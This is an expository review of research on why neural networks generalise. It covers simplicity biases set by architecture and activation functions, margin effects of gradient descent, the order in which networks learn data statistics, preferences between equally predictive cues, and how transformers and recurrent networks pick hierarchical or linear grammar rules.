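With 64 examples, this likelihood is 0.001 for a function wrong on 10% of the patterns and 0.00000001 for one wrong on 25%. At each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues averaged the likelihood over the five functions closest to the target. They multiplied the result by P(K), measured on untrained networks, to predict how complex the learned functions would be. The prediction closely matched the distribution that SGD produced for three targets, both values of σ_w and several training set sizes.

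This calculation separates the sources more cleanly than a swap does, because the likelihood depends only on the target and the training examples, and the prior depends only on the untrained network. Any remaining difference between the prediction and the trained networks measures the optimiser's contribution, which was small here.

Mingard and colleagues attribute the prior to the architecture, but σ_w is a property of the starting weights, and the layers, units and connections were the same throughout. When the researchers replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, varying σ_w barely affected the prior. How much the starting weights matter therefore depends on the activation function, which is part of the architecture.

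For images there are far too many functions to count, so Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the likelihood. Instead, they checked whether the same pattern appeared. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs made more errors as σ_w or the number of layers increased. The advantage of the network with the stronger preference for simplicity shrank when the researchers made the digit task more complex by giving a quarter or half of the training images wrong labels.

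### The components that set the preference

Teney and colleagues found that a network's preference for simple functions depends heavily on its activation function, the function each unit applies to its weighted sum. They drew random weights for small networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern. Almost every ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. In networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and with weight size.

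The reason is that the activation functions respond differently to the scale of their inputs. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output and leaves the shape of the response unchanged. Multiplying the input of tanh by ten turns a gentle slope into nearly a step, and many layers of steps produce a function with many abrupt changes.

Other components also affect the preference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the signal can bypass the non-linear step, lowered complexity for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals by one another, as self-attention does, raised complexity. Width had no effect, so a wider network can represent more functions without favouring more complicated ones.

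Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its units are fixed waves, and training adjusts only their strengths and positions. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it as easily as an ordinary network, but they found that it did not generalise. If gradient descent alone produced the preference for simplicity, this network should have acquired it.

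One experiment tested the role of the starting weights by initializing a simplicity-biased network with weights that computed a complex function and then training it. The trained network did not end at a complex solution, which suggests that the preference for simple functions came from the architecture. This result may not hold for every network, since the effects of the starting weights lasted for thousands of epochs in a convolutional network that Das and colleagues trained with plain SGD.

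Untrained language models have a similar preference. Teney and colleagues started untrained copies of GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, with one random token (a word or piece of a word) and had each generate 100 more. The sequences were more repetitive than random text. As in the small networks, replacing the activation function with ReLU made them even simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. The researchers suggest that this preference could explain why trained language models tend to repeat themselves, but the experiment included only untrained models.

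### Tasks that need complex functions

A preference for simplicity hurts performance when a small change in the input should often change the answer. In one of Teney and colleagues' tasks, a network receives several whole numbers and must predict whether their sum, divided by M, leaves a remainder in the lower half of the possible range. The smaller M is, the more often the correct answer changes as the sum increases. ReLU networks fitted the training examples for M = 10, 7 and 4, but generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the activations, and smaller values of M required a larger scale.

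In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later searched for the best activation function for each task. They represented each function as a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on examples held out of training.

Searching for new activation functions barely improved image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a function very similar to GELU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU. But when the network had to report the class of the same images as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, the new activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. Whether simplicity helps therefore depends on the form of the answer as well as on the inputs.

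Results on tabular data, such as records of electricity prices, were mixed. Across 16 data sets, ordinary ReLU networks were less accurate on average than decision trees, which divide the data at sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap, though on some of the data sets the best functions were simple and ReLU already did well. The largest gains were in arithmetic. On addition modulo 27, networks with learned activation functions generalised about ten times sooner than ReLU networks, which memorised the training examples long before they generalised.

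These gains may not come from complexity alone. The search rewarded accuracy, not complexity. On photographs of house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy even when they were equally complex.

The search also makes architecture harder to separate from data, because it used data to choose part of the architecture. Human designers have done the same more slowly. Teney and colleagues argue that researchers settled on ReLU and similar activation functions by trial and error, largely on image tasks. Within a single training run, the architecture imposes the resulting preference, since new data do not remove it. But the preference suits photographs partly because people kept the designs that worked on them.

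### What gradient descent adds

Gradient descent does not treat all solutions that fit the data alike. The clearest theory concerns the margin, which measures how strongly a network's output favours the correct answer. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the normalised margin on a training example is

y·f(x) / (‖w‖·‖x‖)

where y is the label, f(x) the output, and ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ measure the size of the weights and of the input. Dividing by these sizes matters because doubling all the weights of a ReLU network enlarges its output without changing any of its decisions. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that once the training loss is low enough, gradient descent with very small steps keeps increasing a smoothed version of the normalised margin. Random sampling has no such tendency, because it accepts any weights that fit.

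A large margin may make a network more accurate. Bernstein (2022), in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, shows that a very wide network with a very large normalised margin approximates the combined vote of all the networks that fit the training data. Such a vote is usually more accurate than a typical one of those networks.

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) compared gradient descent with random sampling in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They used only five handwritten digits as training data, so that random weights would sometimes fit. For each network found by sampling, they used gradient descent to train a second network with almost the same margins. Over 1,000 pairs at each width, the two methods led to different average accuracy on new digits. The architecture and the data were the same, so the difference came from the training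 procedure, through something other than the margin.

A second experiment confirmed that the margin does not fully explain accuracy on new data. Farhang and colleagues trained two networks on the same 500 digits, but one was also trained on 1,000 digits with random labels. The networks had similar margins on the shared digits, yet the second was much less accurate on new ones. In a more ordinary setting, though, accuracy did follow the margin closely.

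Gradient descent can also favour a simple function over one with a larger margin. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021) studied small networks trained on two classes that a straight boundary can separate. On symmetric data, gradient descent reached the largest possible margin. After a simple change to the data, it could settle on a linear classifier even though another function had a larger margin.

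The main reply to such results is that networks generalise without gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues found that networks with random weights usually do well on new data if they happen to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues re-examined this experiment and reproduced the result with a different loss, but not with their network of fixed waves. Fitting the training data was therefore not enough for a network to generalise, and its architecture also had to favour the right kind of function.

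The two sets of findings are compatible. In small problems, the architecture's prior is enough for a network to generalise, and gradient descent affects how well it generalises. How much each contributes in large models is unknown, because random sampling would practically never fit a large data set and so cannot be compared directly with gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues themselves think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

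### Simple statistics first

The prior over functions describes which functions training is likely to produce, but gradient descent also learns functions in a typical order. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that a deep network first learns essentially a linear classifier. Later work examined which features of the data the network uses at each stage. The simplest are the average value of each pixel and the covariance, which measures how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve more pixels at once and are needed to describe sharp edges and outlines.

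Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, built synthetic copies of CIFAR-10 that preserve some of these statistics and lose others. For the crudest copy, they drew each class's images from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real photographs in that class, but no higher-order structure. Image generators produced two other, more realistic copies. The researchers trained a ResNet18 on each copy and on the real photographs, starting from the same weights each time, and tested every trained network on real photographs.

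For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on Gaussian images was as accurate as the one trained on photographs. Up to that point, averages and covariances accounted for everything useful the network had learned. Networks trained on the more realistic copies matched the one trained on photographs for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The same order appeared in a fully connected network, other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, so it does not depend on convolution. It also appeared in a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, so it does not require random starting weights.

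Refinetti and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a network with a single unit that separates two classes. Let m be the difference between the average inputs of the two classes, and let Σ be the covariance within the classes. The unit's weights w first move towards

w ∝ m

and then towards

w ∝ Σ⁻¹m

Suppose two uncorrelated features have class means that differ by 2 and 1, and variances within each class of 4 and 0.25. At first the unit gives the first feature twice the weight of the second. Once variance also affects the weights, they are proportional to 2/4 and 1/0.25, so the second feature gets eight times the weight of the first. Higher-order statistics adjust the weights later. The boundary between the classes is a straight line throughout, so the function's form stays equally simple while the statistics that determine it become more complex. Learning simple statistics first is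 therefore different from preferring simple functions.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on synthetic ones. Early in training, but not later, networks could classify synthetic images that matched a class only in their averages and covariances, even though people could not recognise the objects in the CIFAR-10 versions. The researchers also altered real photographs so that each pixel's range of values matched another class. A dog adjusted towards "goldfish" still looks like a dog, with slightly reddish fur. Between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks tended to assign such images to the new class, most often at about step 512.

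For text, Belrose and colleagues proved that the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer combinations. They tested the Pythia language models on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. During training, the models' predictions of this text improved and then worsened, as with images, but later improved again because the models had learned to pick up patterns from their input text.

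Image generators also learn simple statistics before complex ones. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a U-Net to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, the network did equally well on real images and on images drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, the only statistics that the Wiener filter (the best linear denoiser) uses. After that, it did better on the real images.

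Networks might learn simple patterns before complex ones because of the data and not the learning rule. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be the most frequent in nature or in the data people collect. Bardone and colleagues offer a partial answer, using artificial data in which they controlled both the simple and the complex patterns. They proved that the number of examples a simple denoiser needs grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, d, for a pattern in the covariance, but at least as fast as d³ for one that appears only in fourth-order statistics. Ignoring constants, 100 dimensions would mean 100 examples for the first pattern and at least a million for the second. The difference comes from how gradient descent uses the two kinds of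 statistics, so greater frequency is not needed to explain it.

The data still affect the order. If the two patterns are correlated, the proof gives linear growth for both, because learning the simple pattern helps the denoiser find the other. For large language models, the best test would be to change the statistics of the training text and retrain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers seldom do this at realistic scale because of the cost.

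## The choice between cues that predict equally well

When two cues predict the labels equally well, a network biased toward simple functions should use the cue that needs the simpler rule. Researchers test this with ambiguous training sets. In one, every image of class A shows the digit 0 next to a photograph of a car, and every image of class B shows the digit 1 next to a truck. A network can classify all the training images by the digit, by the vehicle or by both. The researchers then test it on images that combine the digit of one class with the vehicle of the other and see which cue its answers follow.

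Two cues that predict the labels equally well can still differ in size, contrast and complexity. Which cue a network relies on may therefore depend on these properties of the data, and not only on the network's own bias.

### One simple cue against many complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built the images of digits and vehicles from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also made artificial data in which they could define simplicity exactly. Each example is a list of 50 numbers, and each number predicts the label perfectly on its own. One number is positive in one class and negative in the other, so a rule that uses it needs only one threshold. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so a rule that uses it needs four. A random rotation then mixes the 50 numbers so that no single input shows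 a cue directly.

Shah and colleagues tested which cues a trained network used by replacing a cue's values with values from randomly chosen examples, which removes the cue's connection to the label. They scored the network on a scale where 1 means its outputs separate the classes perfectly and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the simple cue, but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all the complex cues at once. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a wide fully connected network used only the simple cue even when 249 complex cues were also available.

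The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one. On the images, four convolutional networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, classified new vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when it had to rely on the photographs. Two cues can therefore be equally good on the training images and still differ on new ones.

In another experiment, the simple cue carried no information about the label in 10% of examples, so it allowed at most 95% accuracy. The complex cues, now with seven bands each, still predicted every label, but fully connected networks continued to use only the simple cue and classified 94% to 95% of new examples correctly. The preference for the simple cue therefore held even when the complex cues predicted the label better.

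Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a simple cue and a three-band cue. Gradient descent increases the weights on the simple cue and leaves those on the three-band cue close to their random starting values. In the three-band cue, one class occupies the middle band and the other is split between the two outer bands, so the cue's average value is zero in both classes. This may explain the difference, because the weights on that cue at first get little consistent push in either direction.

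Later work found similar preferences. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that networks still rely on the digits after longer training. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks trained on textures tend to use a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones predict the label better.

### Cues that are equally simple

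Complexity cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also favour some cues over others that are just as simple. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, generated images of the form

x = εyv + w

where y is the label (+1 or −1), v is a fixed pattern, ε is its strength and w is random noise that contains none of v. The network only has to detect whether v appears with a plus or a minus sign. Choosing a different v rotates the data but leaves the problem equally simple. Yet convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which fitted nearly all 10,000 training images whatever the pattern, classified new images well only for some patterns. A plain linear classifier did better.

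Removing the pooling layers made accuracy roughly equal across patterns. Pooling can favour some patterns over others. In its simplest form, it averages neighbouring pixels, so a pair with values 1 and 1 becomes 1, but a pair with values 1 and −1 becomes 0. A uniform pattern therefore survives, while an alternating one disappears. Earlier layers can sometimes compensate by reshaping the pattern before it reaches the pooling layer. Even then, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show in a linear model that pooling can make some patterns much slower to learn.

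They also found a way to rank an architecture's preferred directions without training it. They computed how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input and averaged the result over many random settings of the weights:

G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

Here ∇f(x) lists the output's sensitivity to each pixel. Untrained networks are most sensitive along the directions where G is largest. After training, accuracy was highest for cues along these directions and declined steadily down the ranking. The calculation uses no training data, so the ranking reflects only the architecture and the distribution of starting weights.

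The ranking also mattered for photographs. The researchers marked every CIFAR-10 training image with a faint, simple code that perfectly predicted its class, then tested the trained ResNet-18 on photographs without the code. Accuracy was very low when the code had been in a favoured direction, because the network had relied on it. But the network ignored the code when it was in one of the least favoured directions, and classified the photographs almost as well as usual.

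Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) tested this choice directly in *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*. They divided CIFAR-10 into two classes and gave each image an extra channel containing a simple linear cue. The table shows whether each network used the original image or the added cue.

| Network | Linear cue in a favoured direction | Linear cue in an unfavoured direction |
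|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | Linear cue | Linear cue |
| LeNet (convolutional) | Linear cue | Photograph |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | Linear cue | Photograph |

When the cue was in an unfavoured direction, the convolutional networks relied on the photograph, although this required a more complex rule and led to lower accuracy on new images. The direction of the cue changes the choice in convolutional networks but not in the perceptron. The researchers set the amount of noise to make the switch clear, so the exact point at which it happens has no special meaning. Movahedi and colleagues found a similar dependence on direction in their task with concentric circles, and they also conclude that some architectures may learn a complex solution before a simpler one.

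### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the correct label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, each example combines two cues with values z₁ and z₂:

x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂

The vectors w₁ and w₂ are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and a₁ and a₂ set how large each cue is in the input. Increasing a₁ adds no information, so it would not affect an ideal classifier.

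When both cues were right 90% of the time, trained networks relied more on the larger one. If the difference in size was big enough, they relied more on the larger cue even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with depth and was greater in non-linear networks than in linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues then used images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. A ResNet-18 relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. This may also explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. In another test, a ResNet-18 had learned to classify birds that mostly appeared against matching backgrounds. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the model more accurate on birds against mismatched backgrounds.

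For very wide networks with two layers and ReLU units, they also derived an approximate condition. The network is biased towards the larger cue when

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂) > 0

where μ increases with predictivity. If the cues are equally predictive, the condition always holds. Suppose μ is 1 for one cue and 2 for the other, which correspond to predictivities of about 84% and 98% in the artificial data. If the weaker cue is three times as large, the first bracket is 9 − 4 and the bias favours the weaker cue. If it is only 1.5 times as large, the bracket is 2.25 − 4 and the bias favours the stronger one. By the same measure, linear networks have no bias.

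A later analysis qualifies the result for linear networks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied data that form clusters, some much more common than others. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the best linear fit gives a cluster that makes up a share π of the data the weight

π / (σ² + π)

where σ² is the variance within clusters. When σ² is 1, a cluster with 90% of the data has a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% has a weight of 0.09. When σ² is 0.001, both weights are about 0.99. Linear networks can therefore favour common patterns, but only if examples vary enough within each cluster. Hermann and colleagues' derivation assumes that this variation is small.

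The number of training examples can also affect the choice. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule and whatever the rule leaves undetermined. For example, a simple rule might take 20 bits to describe and leave one label in ten undetermined, with one more bit needed for each of those labels, while a complex rule takes 220 bits and determines every label. With 1,000 examples, the full description takes 120 bits using the simple rule and 220 using the complex one. With 5,000, it takes 520 and 220, so the complex rule gives the shorter description. If both rules determine every label, the simple one gives the shorter description for any number of examples.

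On a partly artificial benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks switched between cues as this account predicts. The networks in Shah and colleagues' work that kept using the simple but unreliable cue may have been trained on too few examples to switch, or may not have behaved like ideal compressors.

### Changing the optimiser

Shah and colleagues observed the preference for simple cues with several optimisers, but Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found a case in which the cues a network uses depend on the optimiser. They trained a two-layer network on data with one cue that needs a single threshold and another with three bands. Gradient descent used only the simple cue, while Adam used both. They proved the difference for sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, so a weak but consistent signal changes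 a weight as fast as a strong one. The network and the data were the same, so the difference came from the training procedure. But the classes overlapped slightly and using both cues gave better accuracy, so the two solutions were not equally good.

Muon, a newer optimiser, makes the updates to a weight matrix more equal in strength across directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes theory for linear networks in which an idealised version of Muon learns all components of the data at the same speed, whereas gradient descent learns the strongest first. But when Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a four-layer perceptron on the digits and vehicles with Muon, the network still used only the digits.

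Yunis got the perceptron to use the vehicle photographs by training it repeatedly. After each round, he identified the three strongest directions in every weight matrix, then retrained the network from new weights with those directions blocked. In the first round, swapping the digits caused errors on nearly 100% of images, and swapping the vehicles had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60%. The architecture therefore did not prevent the network from using the vehicles. But the blocking eventually destroyed the information about the digits, so the later rounds resemble training without the digits more than a free choice between two cues.

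### Networks that learn both cues

One cue can dominate a network's internal representation even when the task requires two. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained perceptrons to report two features of 32 binary inputs through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

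This was partly because the networks learned the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also encode a hard feature in more ways than an easy one, for example by representing combinations of its inputs. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all such combinations and trained the networks on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. *Representation biases* (2025) likewise concludes that learning order explains only part of the difference.

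Features present in 10% of examples accounted for less variation than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks' outputs were correct for both. Architecture also had an effect, which varied with the task. In images of single objects, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly and ResNets shape, although colour was the easiest feature for both to learn. In images with three objects and only two possible answers per feature, both architectures represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

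Even a weakly represented feature can determine a network's output, so the network's internal representation alone is not enough to tell which of two cues it would follow.

### A cue with ten times as many pixels

Suppose each training image contains a circle of 100 pixels and a square of 10. Every pixel in both shapes is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. All other pixels are 0, and the shapes never move. A one-layer linear network starts from zero weights and learns to output the class as 1 or −1.

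Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so all 110 weights stay equal. They stop changing at 1/110, when the circle's 100 pixels contribute 0.91 of the output and the square's 10 pixels contribute 0.09. The network therefore follows the circle whenever the shapes disagree. Its design treats every pixel alike, so its preference for the larger shape comes from the images and the learning rule.

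This is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased. In their data, each cue is sometimes wrong when the other is right, so the labels determine how much to rely on each. Here the cues always agree, so many weightings fit the labels perfectly.

The first control is to rescale the cues. The table shows the circle's share of the output when the square has more contrast.

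| Contrast of the square relative to the circle | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 3.16 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Under gradient descent, a cue's share depends on the sum of its squared pixel values, so the square needs √10, or about 3.16, times the contrast of the circle to match it. Under sign descent, the square needs ten times the contrast of the circle. Cues balanced for one optimiser can therefore be unbalanced for another, and a researcher who used the wrong scale might attribute the remaining preference to the architecture.

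The shapes should also swap sizes, so that the square covers 100 pixels and the circle 10, and each should appear in the other's position. A network that now follows the square was responding to size, while one that still follows the circle is responding to something else about it, such as its outline.

Finally, researchers should train different architectures on the same rescaled images, using several optimisers and many sets of starting weights. If only convolutional networks follow the larger shape, their design contributes to that preference. Removing one component at a time, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did with pooling, can help identify which part is responsible.

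## Grammar rules learned from ambiguous sentences

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "has") to the front, so "The dog does sleep" becomes "Does the dog sleep?" If a sentence has two auxiliaries, only one can move. Researchers use such sentences to build ambiguous training sets in which every question fits two rules.

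The architecture, the training objective, the starting weights and the other sentences in the training data could each favour one of the rules.

### Two rules for the same questions

The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, wherever it stands, so it depends on how the words group into clauses.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
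|---|---|---|
| The dog does chase the cats that do sleep. | Does the dog chase the cats that do sleep? | Does the dog chase the cats that do sleep? |
| The dog that doesn't bark does sleep. | Doesn't the dog that bark does sleep? | Does the dog that doesn't bark sleep? |

In the first statement, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so both rules give the same question. In the second, a relative clause after the subject ("that doesn't bark") puts another auxiliary before the main one, so only the hierarchical rule gives a grammatical question. The training questions are all of the first kind, and the test questions are of the second.

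The test in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) comes from an argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. He argued that people must have an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure, because all children learn the hierarchical rule even though they rarely hear questions of the second kind. Other linguists dispute that children rarely hear such questions. Researchers can use networks to study what a learner needs to arrive at the hierarchical rule, though not to establish what is innate in people.

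McCoy and colleagues generated sentences from a 75-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each statement indicated whether the network should turn it into a question or copy it unchanged. During training, statements with a relative clause on the subject appeared only as sentences to copy.

The networks had two parts, an encoder that reads the statement one word at a time and a decoder that produces the output. Both were recurrent, meaning they keep a running summary of the words so far and update it after each word. McCoy and colleagues compared three update mechanisms: a simple one, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). They also varied attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's earlier summaries, selected either by location alone or by content. The table gives the percentage of test questions that began with the main-clause auxiliary, as a median over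 100 sets of starting weights.

| Update mechanism | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | did not learn the task | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Most designs followed the linear rule, but two favoured the hierarchical one. Changing attention from location-based to content-based raised the figure for the simple network but lowered it for the GRU.

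Part of the gap between the GRU and the LSTM arises because a GRU keeps the numbers in its summary between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's can grow without limit. Unlimited numbers make it easier to count words and so to track their positions. When McCoy and colleagues added such a limit to the LSTM with attention by location, its figure rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the matching GRU lowered its figure from 78% to 54%.

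### Sentence trees as part of the design

A network that prefers the hierarchical rule in one task may not prefer hierarchical rules in general. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a second task, in which the network changes a sentence from past to present tense. "The dog by the trees slept" should become "The dog by the trees sleeps", because the verb agrees with its subject, "dog". A linear rule would make the verb agree with the nearest noun, "trees", and give "sleep". On this task, every recurrent network that read words in sequence made the verb agree with the nearest noun, including those that had favoured the hierarchical rule for questions.

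One design, a network that combines words in the order given by a tree of the sentence's phrases, followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. McCoy and colleagues gave it the correct tree for every sentence. To separate the effect of the tree-shaped design from the effect of the information in the trees, they also tested the tree network with uniform trees that ignored the real phrases, and a sequential GRU with the correct phrases marked by brackets in the text. The table shows the results for questions.

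| | Correct phrases not supplied | Correct phrases supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential GRU | 1 | 35 |
| Tree network | 5 | 99 |

The tree-shaped design and the phrase information interact strongly. The design alone adds 4 points and the phrase information alone adds 34, so the combination would reach 39% if the effects simply added, but it reached 99%. In the tense task, the combination reached 94%, and none of the other three exceeded 7%. The preference therefore depends on correct information about each sentence as well as on the design.

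The tree network could still learn the linear rule. When the training questions fit only that rule, the network learned it perfectly, as measured by the first word of each question.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require building sentence structure into the architecture. Petty and Frank (2021) found in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* that transformers trained from scratch also strongly preferred the linear rule. They attributed transformers' success on grammar tests mainly to massive training sets.

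### Predicting the whole sentence

Later experiments gave a different result for the same architecture. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, point to work by Murty and colleagues in which transformers did learn the hierarchical rule, long after they had fitted the training data. The earlier experiments had used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which scores only the output. Murty and colleagues had used language modelling, which scores the prediction of every word, including the words of the input statement:

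loss = −Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the statement, the marker and the question, in order. The sequence-to-sequence objective leaves out the terms for the statement and the marker.

Ahuja and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with five objectives on five tasks, using five random seeds each. The seed determines a run's random choices, here the starting weights and the order of the examples. With every objective, the models were nearly perfect on new sentences of the kinds seen in training, though one objective scored slightly lower on one task. Only language modelling consistently favoured the hierarchical rule in all five tasks. On English questions it averaged 76%, while the best average the researchers found with the other objectives, after trying many network sizes, was 60%.

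That 60% came from an objective that used the same kind of network as language modelling but scored only the output. This is the cleanest comparison with language modelling because the sequence-to-sequence transformers differed in loss and also had a separate encoder. The output-only objective sometimes matched language modelling on German questions and on passive sentences, so scoring the input is not always necessary. A GRU showed a similar contrast to the transformers, learning the hierarchical rule for questions with language modelling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective.

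Ahuja and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity. The linear rule looks simpler for picking an auxiliary alone, but a network that must predict whole sentences needs a grammar that covers all of them. A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and reuse that description for subjects and objects, whereas a linear grammar must repeat much of it.

To test this, they wrote grammars of both kinds and compared their posterior probabilities, using a prior that favours smaller grammars. They also included a crude grammar in which any kind of word can follow any other. The table gives the log prior and log likelihood, which add up to the log posterior apart from a constant, for two training sets, one with 120 kinds of sentence and one with 12.

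| Grammar | 120 kinds of sentence | 12 kinds of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 − 639 = −1,006 | −169 − 34 = −203 |
| Linear | −619 − 616 = −1,235 | −190 − 30 = −220 |
| Any order | −58 − 2,297 = −2,355 | −51 − 121 = −172 |

With 120 kinds of sentence, the hierarchical grammar has the highest total, and transformers trained on those sentences made the verb agree with its subject nearly every time. With 12 kinds, the crude grammar has the highest total, and the transformers preferred neither rule. These results support the explanation, but they come from only two data sets and depend on grammars that the researchers wrote by hand.

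A trained network can also contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of test questions, and searched for attention heads (the separate units that carry out self-attention) to switch off. The heads left on formed a subnetwork. One such subnetwork followed the hierarchical rule on every test question, and another followed the linear rule on every one. The researchers could find both kinds for most of training. When they added 10,000 questions that fitted only the hierarchical rule to the training data, they no longer found a linear subnetwork. A network's preference may therefore reflect the balance between two rules it has learned, even when its answers follow only one.

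### Why random seeds disagree

Runs varied widely around the 76% average. Ahuja and colleagues' networks differed only in the seed, yet some followed the hierarchical rule on every test question and others did so much less often. McCoy and colleagues had also seen large differences between runs, which ranged from 17% to 90% for the simple recurrent network with attention by content.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trace this disagreement to the training sentences. They kept the transformer, the language-modelling objective and the ambiguous questions the same, and changed only the statements the network had to copy. In some statements, a relative clause interrupts the main clause (centre-embedding), as in "The dog that chases the cats does sleep". In the others, the relative clause comes at the end (right-branching).

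Networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when all the statements in their training data were centre-embedded, but none of 50 seeds produced it when no statements were. In a right-branching sentence, the verb usually follows its subject closely, so a network can predict the verb from the preceding words. A centre-embedded sentence separates the subject from the verb, which makes it useful to keep track of clauses.

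Small changes in the mixture had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule considerably less likely. When 99% of the statements were right-branching, networks consistently followed the linear rule. With no centre-embedded statements at all, they chose among the four auxiliaries more or less at random, so they needed some experience of the sentence type used in the test to follow even the linear rule.

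Qin and colleagues also measured each run's accuracy on the test questions every 2,000 steps. They then averaged the size of the change from one measurement to the next. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% scores 0.6, and one that stays at 0% or 100% scores zero. All the stable runs had settled on one of the two rules, while the runs with intermediate accuracy were still swinging between them. Mixed training data produced more unstable runs, and its stable runs split between the rules, so the seed mattered most when the data supported both rules.

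The variety of sentence structures also affected what the networks learned. With fewer than 5 different structures among the centre-embedded statements, the networks memorised which structures went with which answers. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

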